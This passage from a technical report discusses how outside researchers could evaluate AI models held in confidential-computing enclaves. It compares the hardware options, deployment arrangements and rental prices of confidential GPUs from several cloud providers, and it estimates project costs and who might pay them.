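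The proposal includes three deployment arrangements, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might be willing to take part. Developers may accept an enclave on their own cloud, as in the Gemini pilot, more readily than one on an outside company's cloud, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer much more.

Such an interface, like the fixed menu of operations described earlier, could avoid many code reviews, because an intervention graph is data, so submitting one does not change the enclave's measurement. The developer would still have to watch for a series of harmless-looking requests that together collect enough inputs and outputs to solve for a weight matrix.

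The proposal describes the interface as a design that still has to be built and tested, and the confidential-computing hardware as "production-ready." The hardware description is reasonable for a model that fits on one server but too optimistic for one that needs several, because the route between servers is slow and untested.

Pour Demain has since built part of a similar system. In its work with GLM-5.1, vllm-lens serves as a small fixed interface, because researchers can request activations or supply a steering vector without sending their own hook code. Together with the group's controls on outgoing data, this covers the basic parts of the ICML proposal. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the work could not show whether a developer would accept the limits on what evaluators can extract.

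Trask and colleagues plan to build software that hides a model's architecture. It would be another hybrid, combining the enclave with deferred execution, the technique behind NNsight. NNsight currently needs the names and shapes of the model's parts to build a graph, so the new software would have to offer more general reference points, such as "the activation halfway through the model".

Both hybrids would bring back the overhead of CC mode, and each enclave would still need enough GPUs for the whole model. Several teams could share one enclave to reduce the cost, but its software would then have to keep their experiments private from each other. NDIF's safeguards stop one user's experiment from altering another's, which is a different problem from keeping experiments private.

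NDIF's server code is open source, so a research group could test much of this now by running it in a confidential VM with an open model. A useful first test would be to send the server the same intervention graphs with CC mode on and off, and compare response times with one user and with several. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

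## Availability and price of confidential GPU capacity

To run its own enclave, a research team has to rent GPUs with CC mode switched on. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent ordinary customers machines with one such GPU each. For a model the size of GLM-5.1, a team has to use smaller providers, which rent confidential servers with eight GPUs, often with a minimum rental period.

### One GPU from the large clouds

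Google Cloud's a3-highgpu-1g machine has one 80 GB H100 and an Intel processor with TDX, the same combination as in the Gemini pilot. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can use it in confidential mode only as a spot or flex-start machine. A spot machine is spare capacity that Google can take back at any time, and the team would then have to attest a new VM and reload the weights. With flex-start, the team waits until a machine is free and can then keep it for up to seven days.

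According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, its confidential H100 machine is available in three zones, in Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands, and does not support reservations or clusters of several servers. It also does not support local solid-state disks, so recorded activations would have to go to network storage. In an undated forum thread, *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, a user with enough quota could not start the machine because Google had not enabled the feature for that project. A team with only a week of model access should test that it can start the machine before that week begins.

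Google charges separately for CC mode, and the GPU, processor and memory charges in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* add up to about $0.44 an hour for a spot machine. In June 2026, the price tracker *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g* showed ordinary spot prices of $2.26 to $2.55 an hour in the three regions, so CC mode adds 17 to 19% to the rental price, on top of any slowdown.

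Google's other confidential GPU machine, the G4, has one RTX Pro 6000 and is available in 36 zones. Customers can reserve it or rent it on demand, but Google adds a licence fee for NVIDIA's software. The machine uses AMD's older SEV technology, so a developer that requires SEV-SNP could not use it.

Google can also run confidential systems that researchers cannot order. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud that combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs. Google's public list of confidential machines includes neither that combination nor the A4X Max instances mentioned earlier. Lugani and Narjala also announced that Intel can now verify attestation for Confidential Space. This could help with one weakness of the Gemini pilot, whose evaluators had to rely on Google's own verification.

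Azure's confidential GPU machines come in a single size, with one 94 GB H100 and an AMD processor, according to Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*. In November 2026, CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* listed it at $6.98 an hour in the cheapest region and $8.90 in the most expensive. That is more than twice Google's spot price, but the team does not have to accept spot terms.

None of these machines can hold the 400-billion-parameter model from the opening example, even in FP8. They are better suited to prompt-based tests of small models and to developing research code.

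### What Amazon offers instead

Amazon Web Services (AWS) does not appear to offer NVIDIA's CC mode. It relies instead on its Nitro System, custom hardware and a hypervisor that prevent Amazon's staff from accessing a customer's VM or the data the VM sends to a GPU. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, which *Attestable Audits* used, but these have no GPU.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) made attestation available for its ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs. A customer can shut out its own administrators and then prove which software the machine is running. An AI developer could require this proof before releasing its weights to the machine.

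This might let a team use several GPUs at close to normal speed, since the data would not have to take CC mode's encrypted path. But the developer would have to trust Amazon's hardware and hypervisor instead of the protections built into NVIDIA's GPUs. Saidi, a vice president at AWS, writes that Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the source code of its Nitro Isolation Engine and formal proofs about it, so the developer would not have to rely solely on Amazon's word.

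### Eight GPUs from specialist providers

Phala, which employs Yin and Wang, publishes its prices in *GPU TEE Marketplace*. The European provider Verda publishes its own in *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*. Tinfoil (2026) offers containers with up to eight H200s or B200s and describes itself as the first provider of multi-GPU enclaves.

The table gives prices per GPU. The Google price combines the June base price with the surcharge for CC mode.

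| Provider | GPU | GPUs per confidential VM | Region | Terms | Price per GPU-hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | H100 | 1 | Iowa, Ohio, Netherlands | Spot | $2.70–2.99 | June 2026 |
| Azure | H100 | 1 | Four regions | Pay as you go | $6.98–8.90 | November 2026 |
| Phala | H100 | 1–2 | US West | 24-hour minimum | $3.08 | November 2026 |
| Phala | H200 | 1–8 | US West, India | 24-hour minimum | $5.50 | November 2026 |
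| Phala | B300 | 1–8 | US East, US West | 30-day minimum | $8.50 | November 2026 |
| Verda | RTX Pro 6000 | 1 | EU | On demand | $2.78 | November 2026 |
| Verda | B200 | 8 | EU | On demand | $9.32 | November 2026 |
| Verda | B300 | 8 | EU | On demand | $11.92 | November 2026 |
| Tinfoil | H200 or B200 | Up to 8 | Not given | Monthly commitment | Not given | December 2026 |

Verda also lists spot prices at half the on-demand rate. Tinfoil invites researchers to ask for a discount. Another provider, Corvex, completed a confidential deployment on eight-GPU B200 systems in March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, which gives no price.

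Prices can change a lot during a project. Phala listed an H200 at $3.50 an hour on demand in May 2026, and the November price is 57% higher. A grant budgeted at the May price would now pay for about a third fewer hours.

The premium for CC mode is hard to work out for these providers. Verda's confidential B300 costs 3% more than the $11.57 listed on its ordinary B300 page, but 59% more than the $7.50 listed in its *On-demand NVIDIA® GPU instances*. The two ordinary prices probably date from different times. Verda's confidential B200 costs slightly less than the $9.51 listed on its ordinary B200 page. To work out the premium, a team would need confidential and ordinary prices quoted on the same day.

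Price differences between providers can be larger than the premium for confidential computing. Lyceum's *Pay for what you run* lists an ordinary H200 at $7.09 an hour, well above Phala's price for a confidential one.

None of the providers in the table lists a price for a confidential cluster of several servers. Phala offers dedicated clusters by quote but does not specify whether the servers in a cluster can work together on one model in CC mode. Verda has confidential training across servers on its roadmap and calls it a hard problem that the industry is still solving. A team that needs six servers to fine-tune GLM-5.1 should therefore ask Phala to demonstrate this as well as quote a price.

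### Why capable servers are hard to rent

A server needs more than the right GPUs to do confidential work. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, GPU firmware, driver and confidential mode. The server also needs a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, and someone has to turn the features on.

Spheron, a GPU marketplace, sells confidential computing (CC) mode only with reserved contracts, not on demand. A data-centre partner changes the server's firmware settings before handing the machine over.

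Firmware updates add some risk for the provider. NVIDIA warns that with version 1.6.0 of its Hopper server firmware, a GPU can lose its internal connection to the server during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, and it recommends version 1.7.0. Once a provider using confidential computing has installed version 1.8.0 or later, it cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Providers may prefer to reserve a few servers for confidential customers instead of switching machines between confidential and ordinary use.

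The smallest unit a team can rent also affects the price. In FP8, the 400-billion-parameter model would fit on three H200s, but Protected PCIe requires all eight, which Phala rents for $44 an hour. On Blackwell, the model would fit in a partition of two B300s at $17 an hour, but the 30-day minimum brings the bill to $12,240. The same money would rent the eight H200s for 278 hours, so they are cheaper for projects shorter than that, even though most of their memory would be unused.

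Phala also offers one or two H100s per machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing modes for Hopper support either a single GPU or all eight, so a team that wants to split a model over two H100s should ask how they are connected and which mode they use.

Ordinary GPUs can be rented for much shorter periods. In *Deploying GLM-5.2-FP8 (700B MoE) on Modal*, Silvestre rented eight H200s by the second, and a 20-minute session cost about $12. The same session on Phala's confidential H200s would cost $1,056, because Phala would charge for 24 hours.

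### What 100 hours of research cost

For a planned experiment, the basic rental cost is

cost = hourly price × hours on an ordinary machine × (1 + added time)

According to Silvestre, eight ordinary H200s cost $35.12 an hour on the cloud service RunPod in June 2026. At that rate, a 100-hour job would cost about $3,500. If hooks added 33% to the running time, as measured on GLM-5.1, the job would take 133 hours and cost about $4,700, before any premium for a confidential machine.

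The next table replaces that price with the November prices for confidential servers, on the assumption that the experiment would take 100 hours on each type of server with CC mode off.

| Eight-GPU server | Price per hour | Hours billed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, ordinary, June price | $35.12 | 100 | $3,500 |
| H200, Phala | $44.00 | 133 | $5,900 |
| B200, Verda | $74.56 | 133 | $9,900 |
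| B300, Verda | $95.36 | 133 | $12,700 |
| B300, Phala | $68.00 | 720 | $49,000 |

The last row is so high because of the 30-day minimum. Phala's B300 server becomes cheaper than Verda's only after 513 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use.

The Blackwell totals are less certain than the H200 total. A B200 or B300 should finish the experiment faster than an H200, which would lower the bill. But the slowdown from hooks may be larger, since eager mode in CC mode took 94% longer on a single B200. With that slowdown, the B200 total would be about $14,500. Verda's spot price would reduce that to around $7,200 if the experiment can tolerate interruptions.

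If a team only needs the model's answers, the cost per token is more useful than the hourly price. Phala (2026) ran GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, on eight H200s in an enclave. With 64 simultaneous requests and prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the server generated 1,644 tokens per second. If the server rents for $44 an hour, a million generated tokens would cost about $7.40. Research that uses hooks would cost considerably more.

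### Costs outside the formula

A rented server costs money even while it is idle during code review. In the earlier example of a project with 100 code changes, next-day reviews took 20 working days even with a mock model. Renting eight H200s from Phala for those four weeks would cost about $29,600. If the experiments needed 133 hours, the server would be in use for a fifth of the four weeks.

Turning the server off during each review may not save money. Under the rules Phala published in May, each restart of a stopped GPU machine starts a new 24-hour minimum charge, so a team that restarted it every day would pay as much as one that left it running. It is better to collect several approved experiments before starting the server.

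A single RTX Pro 6000 from Verda costs about a sixteenth as much per hour as the eight H200s. A team could develop on it, using a small stand-in model to test attestation and find crashes, then rent the H200 server for the final runs.

Storage is a smaller expense. Phala and Tinfoil both charge about $0.10 per gigabyte per month, even while the machine is stopped. Activations from one GLM-5 layer for a billion tokens take 12.3 TB, so keeping them would cost about $1,230 a month. Keeping activations from all 78 layers would cost about $96,000 a month, if the provider could store that much.

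Engineering time is harder to estimate. A researcher quoted by Tinfoil called Azure's confidential containers "a nightmare to set up correctly" and said that the same work took less than 20 minutes on Tinfoil. Tinfoil is a vendor and chose the testimonial, and the 20 minutes covers only deployment. Adapting research software and finding the cause of slow runs would take longer. At an assumed $100 an hour, two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $8,000, more than the computing for the H200 experiment.

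Legal work can also cost more than the GPUs. At an assumed 20 hours and $300 an hour, it would cost $6,000. A developer that used the same agreement and approved software for several research teams would pay much of this only once.

### Who could pay

Many research grants could cover the rental cost of a short project. The $9 million award that funds NDIF would cover about 23 years of renting eight confidential H200s at $44 an hour in total, although NDIF also has to pay for staff and software. A funder could rent one server by the month and share it among several teams, which would make the minimum rental terms much less of a problem. If four teams each used Phala's B300 server for a quarter of the 30 days, each would pay $12,240.

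Researchers may also be able to get time on large computers through public programmes, such as the US National AI Research Resource and the UK's AI Research Resource, but it is unclear whether either can provide CC mode. Isambard-AI, one of the British machines, uses NVIDIA's Grace processors, which have neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. A team should check whether CC mode is available before applying, because ordinary GPU hours would not help if the developer requires an enclave.

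AI developers could also pay for the GPU time, since several thousand dollars is a small expense for them and they already have the staff to prepare the model. It is unclear whether any developer has a standing programme that funds confidential capacity for outside researchers. The Gemini pilot shows that a developer will take part in such a project, but its participants did not publish the cost or say who paid.

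If the developer pays, the researchers need to keep control of the schedule, since whoever starts a PySyft enclave can also turn it off. A funder could avoid this problem by renting the server directly, or the developer could give the researchers a fixed budget to spend with a provider they choose.
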